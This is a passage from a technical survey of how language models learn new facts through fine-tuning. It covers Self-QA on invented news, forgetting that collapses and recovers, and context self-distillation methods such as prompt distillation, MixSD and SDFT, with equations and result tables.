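Lampinen and colleagues then prompted a model to expand the training data. The model reworded and reversed individual sentences, and inferred what followed from each document with the rest of the dataset in the prompt. Adding these inferences to the training data improved fine-tuning on every main test, and it often did better than putting the original dataset in the prompt. The fine-tuned model did not necessarily get better at drawing conclusions, because it could now learn many of them as facts. The method works to the extent that the conclusions users will need can be generated in advance.

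### Questions about invented news

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) had models write their own exercises. The study used 75 invented news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, each with five multiple-choice questions on its consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone.

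The researchers then tried training on model-written paraphrases, discussions of the news's implications, and questions and answers (Self-QA). In Self-QA, a simple relative of context self-distillation, the model first wrote questions about a news item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt. It then trained on the questions and answers without the item.

Self-QA worked best. In mathematics and coding, it helped the larger models do almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt, but gains were smaller in the other subjects. Paraphrases were largely ineffective for the 14-billion-parameter model.

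Self-QA had an advantage because its training answers included written reasoning, and the test also asked for reasoning before the final choice. Park and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which makes every method look better. By the end of training, models given ordinary fine-tuning on the news had almost always fallen to zero accuracy. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so those models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Self-QA may therefore have helped partly by preserving the model's ability to answer questions.

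The model learned almost nothing when the news was put back into the training conversation before the answer. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. The model can take the answer from the text in front of it, as it can when translating a fact from French. Lampinen's team saw a milder effect with generated inferences, which taught the model more when each sentence was a separate training example. A textbook that defines a term and then uses it may be poor training material for the same reason.

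Training on the news could also make a model worse at using the same news in a prompt. As Qwen2.5-7B got better at answering questions about invented events from memory, its accuracy with the news in the prompt fell. Park and colleagues saw such a fall in most of their runs, though longer training often reversed it. They named it the curse of overexposure and suspect that too much exposure disrupts the parts of the model that use information in a prompt, but their experiments do not identify the cause. A company that fine-tunes a model on its manual and also retrieves passages from the manual for each question could miss the damage if it tested the model only without the passages.

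## Old biographies after new ones: recall that collapses and returns

Using their news items, Park and colleagues found that longer training can sometimes undo damage from earlier training. Similarly, a model learning about new people can lose the ability to recall facts about people it already knew, then partly regain it, even though the new training data never mentions those people.

### Fast losses and slow gains

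Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, pretrained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The sentences used many wordings and appeared in random order, the conditions under which Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned to attach facts to names. To measure recall, they checked how well the model predicted each attribute in new sentences about the same people. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people.

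The model's recall of facts about the original people fell sharply within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Larger groups of new people did more damage. Mixing in biographies of the original people (replay) did not prevent the early fall, but it limited the damage and helped the model regain some of what it had lost. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen but knew poorly caused no such fall. In a test with 120,000 rarely mentioned people, it raised accuracy on facts about them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. The early loss therefore seems to come from the new people and not from further training itself.

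Part of the problem is that the model starts fine-tuning overconfident about people it has never seen. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each of 100 equally common majors a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 nats. But as soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its pretraining data, its loss on unseen people rose above that of uniform guessing, because it gave high probabilities to wrong answers. It was still less confident about unseen people than about familiar ones, so its confidence could help detect some of these guesses. Zucchet and colleagues argue that fine-tuning takes many steps to correct this overconfidence, and that recall of old facts worsens in the meantime.

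Zucchet and colleagues first checked whether new names had disrupted the model's attention. If so, the old facts might have remained in the weights but become inaccessible. The attention patterns hardly changed, unlike in Dang and colleagues' experiments, where attention to the name fell. A small network with no attention, trained to associate 8,192 random keys with 30 possible values, showed the same rapid loss of old associations when it learned new pairs. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that new associations corrupt the old ones in the feed-forward blocks.

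They also trained a model on one group of people after another. At small learning rates, recall of an earlier group sometimes improved again after its initial fall, without any replay. They did not explain this recovery, but it suggests that the old associations were not always destroyed.

### Forgetting that reverses

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that a model can keep facts it seems to have forgotten. The researchers pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Retraining the model for one pass on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the other half, to 96 percent even when the retraining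 started from the end of the last stage. The retraining did not include the answers in the test half, so the model must have kept them.

They named this spurious forgetting, meaning that performance falls although the knowledge remains. In their view, the model loses its task alignment, the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. This resembles the case where a model stores a fact but can't extract it, except that here the model could extract the fact before.

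Palit and colleagues found a case in which recall returns without retraining on old questions. They pretrained a small transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B, with 2,000 in each. For every attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, then gave people in A answers from the first half and people in B answers from the second. Hometowns in A might include Trieste and Hamburg, and those in B Lisbon and Oslo. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, without replay. The new people's answers came from both halves in one version, called C, and only from B's half in the other, called B′.

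Training on C slowly and steadily reduced recall of both old sets. Training on B′ hardly affected recall of B at first, but recall of A went through three phases, which Palit and colleagues call collapse, recovery and erosion. In a transformer with the usual feed-forward blocks, recall of A fell from about 100 to 53 percent by step 30, climbed back to 93 percent, then slowly declined to 75 percent. In their main model, which had only attention blocks, recall of A fell as low as 12 percent.

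How much the model had learned, rather than how long it had trained, determined when the collapse ended. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the main model's recall of the old biographies reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but at that point the model could always recall between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

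### A memory whose keys share a part

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a two-layer network that stores 128 facts in each of the sets A, B and B′. Each fact i has a key, which represents the question, and an answer chosen from 32 tokens. The key is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a vector of length 1 that all keys share, and eᵢ is a random vector of length 1 that belongs to this fact alone. The number α, 0.5 in the main runs, sets how much the keys have in common. Real questions overlap in this way too, since two questions about hometowns may differ only in the name.

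The network turns the key into a hidden state h, rescales the state to a fixed length, and converts the result into probabilities for the answers:

hᵢ = W₁ kᵢ

pᵢ = softmax(W₂ √d hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the trained weights and d is the number of dimensions. The rescaling is a form of normalisation, which every transformer block also contains.

Now train the network on n new facts. Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of new fact b. One step with learning rate η changes the first layer by

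ΔW₁ = −(η/n) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ

As with Bergadena and Milan, the step also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, in proportion to the overlap between the keys:

Δh_a = ΔW₁ k_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

The overlap between the two keys is

k_b · k_a = α + √(α(1 − α)) (μ · e_a + μ · e_b) + (1 − α) e_b · e_a

In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular. The terms after α are therefore small, and they vary in sign from one new fact to another. Dropping them leaves

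Δh_a ≈ −ηα δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the gradients δ_b. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on a, so every old hidden state moves by the same amount in the same direction. This is the common shift.

The shift is large only if the new facts push in similar directions. Suppose the model starts by giving each half of the answers a total probability of 0.5 for every new person. With B′, every correct answer is in the second half, so every fact moves probability from the first half to the second. With C, about half the facts move probability each way, so the changes mostly cancel. Only B′ therefore produces a large shift, which harms A because A's answers are in the first half.

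The shift also builds up much faster than the model learns individual facts. The component the gradients share reaches every hidden state with a weight of α = 0.5. The gradient of a single new fact reaches its own state with a weight of about 1/n = 1/128, which is 64 times smaller.

### A hidden fact in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. The first indicates which half of the candidate cities the answer is in, and the second picks a city within that half. Let the readout vectors be (−1, 1) for Trieste, (−1, −1) for Hamburg, (1, 1) for Lisbon and (1, −1) for Oslo. Each city's score is the dot product of its readout vector and the hidden state, and the answer is the city with the highest score.

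Ilse Varnholt, whose hometown in this example is Trieste, starts with the state (−1, 0.5). Training on new people then adds a common shift of (3, 0). In the last row of the table, training also changes her own second coordinate by −0.8.

| Hidden state | Trieste | Hamburg | Lisbon | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning: (−1, 0.5) | **1.5** | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| After the shift: (2, 0.5) | −1.5 | −2.5 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
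| Shift subtracted: (−1, 0.5) | **1.5** | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Individual change, shift subtracted: (−1, −0.3) | 0.7 | **1.3** | −1.3 | −0.7 |

After the shift, the model answers "Lisbon", but Trieste still leads Hamburg by 1, as before. Subtracting the shift restores the right answer here but not in the last row, because there the information that distinguished Trieste from Hamburg has changed.

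Palit and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained models. When the attention-only transformer's recall of A was at its lowest, 12 percent, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86 percent of A's facts.

### Why the shift recedes

Normalisation gives every state the same length, so a larger shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. If we rescale Ilse's state to length 1, its second coordinate is 0.45 before the shift and 0.24 after.

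At first, this helps the model with the new people. For example, someone from Lisbon might have the state (2, −0.5), which makes the model answer "Oslo". The second coordinate is wrong, and increasing the first reduces the effect of that error. The model is confidently wrong about many new people in this way, as Zucchet and colleagues found, so training keeps enlarging the shift.

Eventually the model learns this person's hometown, and the state becomes, say, (2, 0.5). After rescaling to length 1, Lisbon leads Oslo by 0.49. If the first coordinate shrank to 1, the lead would grow to 0.89, so the same training now favours a smaller shift. The shift comes from W₁ acting on μ, which all keys share, so reducing it for the new people also reduces it for the old ones.

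In the two-layer network, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent. Reducing the shared part of the keys, or drawing the new answers from both halves, produced gradual forgetting instead of a collapse. Even with all three conditions in place, recovery was incomplete, because the force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and W₂ keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Freezing W₂ during fine-tuning raised the recovered recall of A from 56 to 61 percent.

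### Taking the shift away

If the shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should restore recall of the old facts. Palit and colleagues tested this in the transformer by measuring how fine-tuning had changed the logits for each old fact in A. They averaged these changes over all facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. In the version with feed-forward blocks, recall at the low point rose from 53 to 99 percent.

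With only the average change kept, recall still collapsed and recovered, but it fell less than in the trained model. The average change brings old facts close to the point where recall fails, and changes specific to each fact then push many of them past it.

They also found that 84 percent of the shift in the attention-only transformer came from the weights that determine what attention writes into the hidden state, and 11 percent from those that determine where the model attends. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns stay stable, but it means that attention blocks, too, can store damaged associations.

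Preventing the collapse does not necessarily improve final recall of the old facts. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared part of every update in the two-layer network, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent in ordinary training. Replay, which repeated 16 of A's 128 facts in training, raised the lowest recall of the others from 17 to 50 percent, but their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

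### The test in OLMo 2 1B

Pretrained language models learn from real text, so nobody controls how much their keys overlap. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, and tracked 422 old facts from CounterFact, a collection of facts such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. Before fine-tuning, the model's first predicted token was right for 87 percent of them. For most of the rest, it ranked the right answer above other possible answers but below a continuation that was not an answer.

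They trained the model on one of two kinds of new facts, again without replay. The facts were about either invented people, with companies, cities, countries and languages assigned at random, or real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. No new answer began with the same token as any tracked old answer.

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then eroded. With a set four times as large, recall fell further and stayed low longer. With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

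Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a name hints at the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so once the model favours the right group of answers, the shift cannot help it choose among them. A product's name often does hint at its maker, since a car probably comes from a carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training does not reverse it. What helps a model generalise about new facts may therefore keep old ones inaccessible. However, the two sets also differed in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model they tested.

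The old facts used varied prompts, so the researchers could not average a shift in the logits and subtract it. They edited the weights instead. In the derivation, the shared part of the update is −η√α δ̄ μᵀ, a rank-one matrix that links a single input direction to a single output direction. Singular value decomposition splits any weight change into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. The researchers removed the largest piece from the change in each of 112 weight matrices, tested the edited model, then restored the weights before continuing training.

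| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random piece of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged. The edit shows that many facts the model could no longer recall were still stored in it, including after training on real products, where recall had never recovered.

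The edit is less impressive as a repair, because it also removes part of what the model has learned. It is fairer to compare the edited model with the unedited model at an earlier point in ordinary training, when it recalled as many new facts. For real products, the edited model recalled 66 percent of the new facts and 79 percent of the old ones. The unedited model recalled 72 percent of the old facts at the matching point, so the edit's advantage was 7 points, not 24.

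### The damage that remains

The erosion comes from the small terms that the derivation dropped. The term e_b · e_a differs for every pair of facts, so it moves each old state in a different direction, and normalisation does not reverse these movements. They accumulate while the model still makes errors on the new facts. When the two-layer network gave a wrong answer for a fact in A, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

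This is the same kind of interference that grows as names become more similar. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan and colleagues, also describes an effect that fades as the model learns the new facts, but Palit and colleagues show that such an effect can temporarily hide almost all of the old facts.

If random identifiers resemble real cities mainly through a component common to all keys, as suggested earlier, learning facts about them would mainly produce a shift common to all keys. In Kaplan and colleagues' main comparison, the new and old answers were the same countries, so the contributions to this shift would mostly cancel. Their training data also included known facts, which would counteract any remaining shift.

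### What one accuracy score can miss

After 80 training steps on invented people, OLMo 2 1B answered 28 percent of the old questions correctly, which looks like the loss of two thirds of what it had known. The edited weights show that most of those facts were still there. A single score cannot distinguish lost facts from facts the model still holds but fails to recall, and it also depends on when the model is tested. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* that many methods for preventing forgetting still allow a temporary drop when a new task begins. Researchers had probably overlooked this drop because they usually tested models only after each task.

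How much a model appears to forget also depends on the form of the question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 65 to 44 percent. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on a subset of these questions when the answers were offered as options. Of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, 77 percent failed afterwards because the answer was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90 percent of the 300. Some of the other answers were wrong, so presentation does not explain the whole fall.

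A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still give the original statement a higher probability than it did before training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B learned 20 invented facts one at a time. When the training for each fact just repeated one statement, the model ended up answering only 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. For facts on which it failed every question, the original statement's log-probability kept a median of 69 percent of its gain from training. About 69 percent of the wrong answers contained material from facts learned later, much as Ilse's hometown became Lisbon.

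These traces are weaker evidence than Palit and colleagues' edits, because a model can still assign a statement a higher probability than before without being able to use it. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered, and their models also got worse at general tasks.

Some forgetting is real loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model with six million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it little capacity to store more. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a KL penalty to keep its predictions on its own earlier text from changing. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish under the same kind of penalty without getting worse at English.

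## Training on answers the model writes itself

A model can write its own training answers if the trainer puts the new fact in its prompt. In context self-distillation, the model then trains to give the same answers without the fact in the prompt. When it learns where Ilse Varnholt works, only "Trieste" has to be new to it, and the rest of the answer can be in words it would have chosen anyway. In distillation, one model (the student) usually learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Here they are the same model, but only the teacher has the fact in its prompt. Self-QA, which worked best on Park and colleagues' invented news, is a simple version of this method.

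### Prompt distillation

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, taught models the contents of ordinary documents this way. Their method, prompt distillation, has four steps:

1. Give the model a document and have it write questions, with enough randomness to make them varied.
2. Have it answer each question with the document in its prompt, again with a good deal of randomness.
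3. Run the original model over the document, question and answer, and record its probabilities for the next token at every position in the answer.
4. Run the student, which is the same model with a LoRA adapter, over the question and answer alone, and train the adapter to reproduce those probabilities.

The loss is

L = (1/n) Σⱼ KL(softmax(cⱼ/T) ‖ softmax(sⱼ/T))

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the answer, cⱼ are the teacher's logits with the document, and sⱼ are the student's without it. The temperature T was 2, which flattens both distributions so that less likely tokens count for more. The formula resembles the frozen-copy penalty, but this fixed model can see the new fact, so matching it teaches the fact instead of resisting it.

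With T equal to 1, the gradient on each logit is again the predicted probability minus the target. Suppose that after "She", the model gives "keeps" a probability of 0.7 and "tends" 0.2, with or without the document. The gradient on both logits is then zero, so training doesn't push either one. Ordinary fine-tuning on "keeps" would give gradients of −0.3 for "keeps" and 0.2 for "tends", which raise the first logit and lower the second. The document raises the probability of "Trieste" from 0.001 to 0.95, so distillation gives that word a gradient of −0.949, close to the −0.999 from ordinary fine-tuning.

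Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews, with about 200 documents and 1,000 questions from each. The model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, without seeing the test questions. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over the four sources.

| Training | Without documents | With retrieved documents |
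|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 89.2% |
| Document training | 46.5% | – |
| Question-answer fine-tuning | 80.7% | – |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% | 90.0% |

Prompt distillation scored within a point of retrieval. But the untrained model already answered 61 percent of the Wikipedia questions correctly, so many of those facts were not new to it.

The question-answer baseline also used the model's own answers, sampled with less randomness, so the gap of almost 8 points comes mainly from matching whole distributions instead of single tokens, not from the model's own wording. Random answers help distillation because it uses them only as contexts in which to match the student's probabilities to the teacher's. If an answer contains a bad word, the teacher's probabilities still favour a better one. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce the bad word, and more random answers lowered that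 method's average to 78.3 percent.

A stronger teacher did not give better results: when Llama 3 70B supplied both the answers and the probabilities, the average was 87.8 percent. Kujanpää and colleagues think that part of the student's training then goes toward imitating another model's style. The exception was a Qwen model with three billion parameters, which learned more from a larger model's answers, probably because its own were poor.

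Distillation reduced forgetting but did not prevent it. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Llama's score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 percent after prompt distillation and to 31.9 percent after question-answer fine-tuning.

### The objective and the data

Other experiments separate the effect of distillation from that of the training text. In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) trained a small LoRA module for each document. Their loss makes the student match the teacher's internal states at every layer as well as its output probabilities. They tested the modules on QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens.

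Trained on the same model-written summaries, the model scored 32.1 percent with next-token training and 38.3 percent with distillation. Trained on a mixture of summaries, questions and passages about how things in the document relate, it scored 36.6 and 40.0 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so neither objective taught the model much that it could use directly. Adding a second module that had learned from other documents how to answer such questions raised the scores for the mixture to 58.4 percent with next-token training and 60.5 percent with distillation. Better data and practice at answering evidently close much of the gap between the two objectives.

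In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the distillation loss fixed and varied only the data. Their student was Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on English text from before 1931, so later events were almost certainly new to it. Seven leading language models each wrote training questions and answers from Wikipedia summaries, then revised them based on how well Talkie learned. Talkie's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later people and events rose from 39 percent to between 48 and 61 percent, depending on which model had prepared the data. Its accuracy on older knowledge, 48 percent before training, stayed between 47 and 50. The new-fact scores are somewhat too high because the models revised their data using the same questions. Even so, the scores differed by up to 12 points with the same loss, which is more than the gap between objectives in most of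 these comparisons.

### Mixing two predictions

Seeing the answer can change how a model writes. It might reply with one word where it would normally reason first. The method in *MixSD* tries to keep the targets closer to the model's usual style by building each one from two predictions of the original model:

- The expert conditional, p(· | x⁺, y₍<t₎), predicts the next token when the prompt x⁺ contains the question and the correct answer.
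- The naive conditional, p(· | x, y₍<t₎), predicts it when the prompt x contains only the question.

At each position, both conditionals continue the same text so far, y₍<t₎. The trainer adds the naive token to the text with probability λ, the mixing rate, and the expert token otherwise. A program checks whether the finished answer is correct. If not, the trainer tries again, up to ten times, and then drops the example. The model then trains on the mixed answer with the same loss as question-answer fine-tuning, which treats each chosen token as the only right one, whereas prompt distillation matches whole distributions.

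Suppose the question is "Where does Ilse Varnholt keep the lighthouse?" and the model would answer in five words.

| Next word | Probability with the fact | Probability without the fact | Loss when it is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| keeps | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| at | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Trieste | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The total loss is 8.4 nats, of which 6.9 come from the one word that needs the fact. If a person had written the target as "Place of work: Trieste", and the model gave "Place" a probability of 0.001, "of" 0.5, "work" 0.05 and the colon 0.9, the total would be 17.6 nats. Of that total, 10.7 nats would only train the model on the phrasing.

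If each conditional always supplies its most probable word, as in most of the experiments, both write "She keeps it at", and then the expert adds "Trieste" while the naive conditional adds, say, "Hamburg". At a mixing rate of 0.5, half the attempts end in "Hamburg" and fail the check, but the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a thousand. Mixing gains nothing in this example, because the expert alone would have written the same accepted answer. It can help only when seeing the answer changes the rest of what the expert writes. For example, if the expert would reply just "Trieste", a naive token at the beginning could start the model's usual reasoning, and the expert could still supply the city later.

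### Recall and general ability

*MixSD* tests the method on KGFact, a set of facts about an invented world. The facts form a graph of invented names, grouped into domains such as people, places and organisations. Relations such as "is employed by" or "resides in" link the names at random, and each question has one right answer. The smaller version has five domains of ten names each, and the larger has seven domains of 25.

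The table shows results for the smaller version. General ability is the average score on three mathematics tests, a coding test and MMLU, which tests knowledge in many subjects. In on-policy self-distillation, the model first attempts an answer without seeing the fact. It then learns to match, at each token of that attempt, the prediction it would have made if given the fact.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, new facts | Qwen3-8B, general ability | Qwen3-1.7B, new facts | Qwen3-1.7B, general ability |
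|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72.2 | 0% | 56.5 |
| Question-answer fine-tuning | 100% | 46.1 | 99% | 14.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99% | 61.8 | 99% | 5.1 |
| Mixing, rate 0 | 100% | 66.7 | 96% | 8.6 |
| Mixing, rate 0.3 | 99% | 70.0 | 100% | 39.9 |
| Mixing, rate 0.5 | 97% | 72.4 | 97% | 40.3 |
| Mixing, rate 0.7 | 73% | 70.8 | 71% | 36.1 |

At a rate of 0.5, the larger model learned nearly all the facts with no measurable loss of general ability, but at 0.7 it recalled far fewer. The smaller model lost a good deal of general ability even at the best rate. At rate 0, where the expert writes the whole answer, it did worse than after standard fine-tuning.

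The recall test repeats the training questions, so it does not show whether the models could use the facts when a question is worded differently. Another test put the relevant fact in the prompt among 50 others. Standard fine-tuning cut the smaller model's accuracy on this test from 100 to 9 percent, while mixing at rate 0.5 cut it to 79 percent. Park and colleagues saw similar damage with their invented news.

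Qwen3-8B also learned less with mixing on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 real questions that are hard for models. It answered 2.5 percent correctly before training. After one pass, it answered 16.8 percent correctly with standard fine-tuning and 9.3 percent with mixing at rate 0.5. Its general ability score was 30.4 with standard fine-tuning and 70.0 with mixing. Mixing may have protected general ability here partly because the model learned fewer facts.

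A second invented dataset, KGFunc, teaches seven operations on a number's digits, each under a meaningless label. It also tests 20 easy operations, such as reversing the digits, that the model never trained on but can infer from examples in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these fell from 65.4 to 2.4 percent after standard fine-tuning, and to 28.6 percent after fine-tuning with mixing at a rate of 0.3. Even with mixing, then, fine-tuning seriously damaged a skill close to the training task, although general ability fell by only about 6 points.

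### Do unlikely targets cause forgetting?

*MixSD* hypothesizes that improbable target tokens cause forgetting, and its measurements can be used to test this. The table counts target tokens that the original model gave a probability below about 1 in 3,000.

| Model and targets | Very unlikely tokens | Share of all target tokens | Fall in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, standard | 818 | 33.2% | 42 points |
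| Qwen3-1.7B, rate 0 | 758 | 13.2% | 48 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, rate 0.5 | 864 | 5.7% | 16 points |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 572 | 27.7% | 39 points |
| Qwen3-4B, rate 0 | 1,075 | 4.9% | 6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, rate 0.5 | 2,339 | 2.7% | 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 1,027 | 41.7% | 26 points |
| Qwen3-8B, rate 0 | 913 | 11.8% | 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, rate 0.5 | 1,000 | 3.5% | none |

The share of unlikely tokens falls sharply, but their number mostly does not. In the four-billion-parameter model, the targets that did the least damage contained four times as many unlikely tokens as the standard ones. The share fell because the targets were much longer. For this model, the standard targets had about 2,100 tokens and those at a rate of 0.5 had about 87,000 (calculated by dividing the counts by the shares). Unlikely tokens therefore cannot each do a fixed amount of harm. They may do less harm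 when many ordinary tokens surround them, but the result for the smallest model at a rate of 0 is evidence against this too. Its targets had a much lower share of unlikely tokens than the standard ones but did more damage.

A simpler possible explanation is that long targets preserve the habit of reasoning before answering. Standard fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, whose word problems need several steps of working, from 91.8 to 29.3 percent, but cut its MMLU score only from 73.1 to 67.4 percent. The smallest model's errors also support this explanation. After it learned the larger invented world by standard fine-tuning, 48 percent of its MMLU errors were short, formulaic answers without reasoning, and another 51 percent contained invented names from the training data. After mixing, most of its errors were ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Comparing short and long targets with the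 same average probability per token could separate the effect of length from that of likelihood.

*MixSD* also examines which weights changed. It estimates the sensitivity of each weight with the Fisher information,

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

over 979 examples from the general tests. A high Fᵢ means that a small change to weight θᵢ strongly affects the model's predictions. For a change Δθ, the alignment ratio is

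R = (Σᵢ Fᵢ Δθᵢ² / Σᵢ Δθᵢ²) / (average of Fᵢ)

A ratio above 1 means that training changed the sensitive weights more than the others. Across about 40 checkpoints for each model size, the correlation between R and the fall in general ability was between 0.56 and 0.82. The correlation between the total squared change in the weights, Σᵢ Δθᵢ², and the same fall was between 0.02 and 0.34.

This supports the view that the direction of a change matters, but the ratio R doesn't include how far the weights moved. For small changes, the expected damage depends on Σᵢ Fᵢ Δθᵢ², which is proportional to R times the size of the change. In Qwen3-8B, that product was about 72 (1.16 × 61.9) after standard fine-tuning and about 80 (0.92 × 86.5) after mixing at rate 0.5. Mixing should therefore have done slightly more damage, but it did none. In the smallest model, on-policy self-distillation had the lowest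 ratio of the methods compared, 0.49, but the largest fall in ability, 51 points. Its change was about 20 times the size of the one from standard fine-tuning. Neither the ratio nor the size of the change explains the forgetting by itself, and the changes may be too large for an estimate made at the starting weights.

### Correcting the model's own attempts

Prompt distillation compares student and teacher along answers that the teacher wrote with the fact in view. When the student later answers alone, it may begin differently and end up in sentences it never practised. On-policy self-distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the text during training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version SDFT. For each question x, the student writes an attempt y. The teacher has the question and a worked answer in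 its prompt, plus the source article when the aim is to teach facts, and gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the attempt. The loss is

L = average over y of Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

where pₜ is the student's distribution after the first t − 1 tokens of the attempt and qₜ is the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. A teacher that never changed gave worse results, and one that copied the student at every step made training unstable.

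In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was taught about natural disasters in 2025 from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year, relied on the articles without referring to them.

| Training | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Document training | 9% | 7% |
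| Question-answer fine-tuning | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The teacher needed both the article and the answer in its prompt. When it had only the article, the student's score fell to 75 percent. The trained student also copied the teacher's phrasing, so it sometimes began with "Based on the text" although it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this.

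Shenfeld and colleagues report much less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning, but they measured forgetting after teaching skills such as using software tools, not the disaster facts. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. On science questions, a three-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better.

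### When the attempt never reaches the fact

In another experiment, on-policy self-distillation (SDFT) barely taught models any new facts. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) used questions about news from after the models' training cutoffs. Three models with three to eight billion parameters learned to answer 36 to 48 percent of the questions with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 6 to 10 percent with SDFT. The models trained with SDFT kept more of their general ability, though this is easier when a model learns so little.

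They blame the student's attempts. In the lighthouse example, if the student writes "She keeps it at Hamburg", the comparison just before "Hamburg" is useful, because the teacher strongly prefers "Trieste" there. But if the student writes "I have no information about Ilse Varnholt", the attempt may contain no position where "Trieste" could come next. The teacher can then correct the tone of the refusal without teaching where the lighthouse is. Similarly, a model that has never seen a company's internal procedures will rarely mention them in its attempts. *RoCo-ACE* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, addresses this by adding an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the facts that an attempt leaves out.

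The direction of the KL divergence can also weaken the lesson. In the forward direction, the gradient on the logit for "Trieste" is p − q, the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the reverse direction, which SDFT's formula uses, it is

p × (log(p/q) − KL(p‖q))

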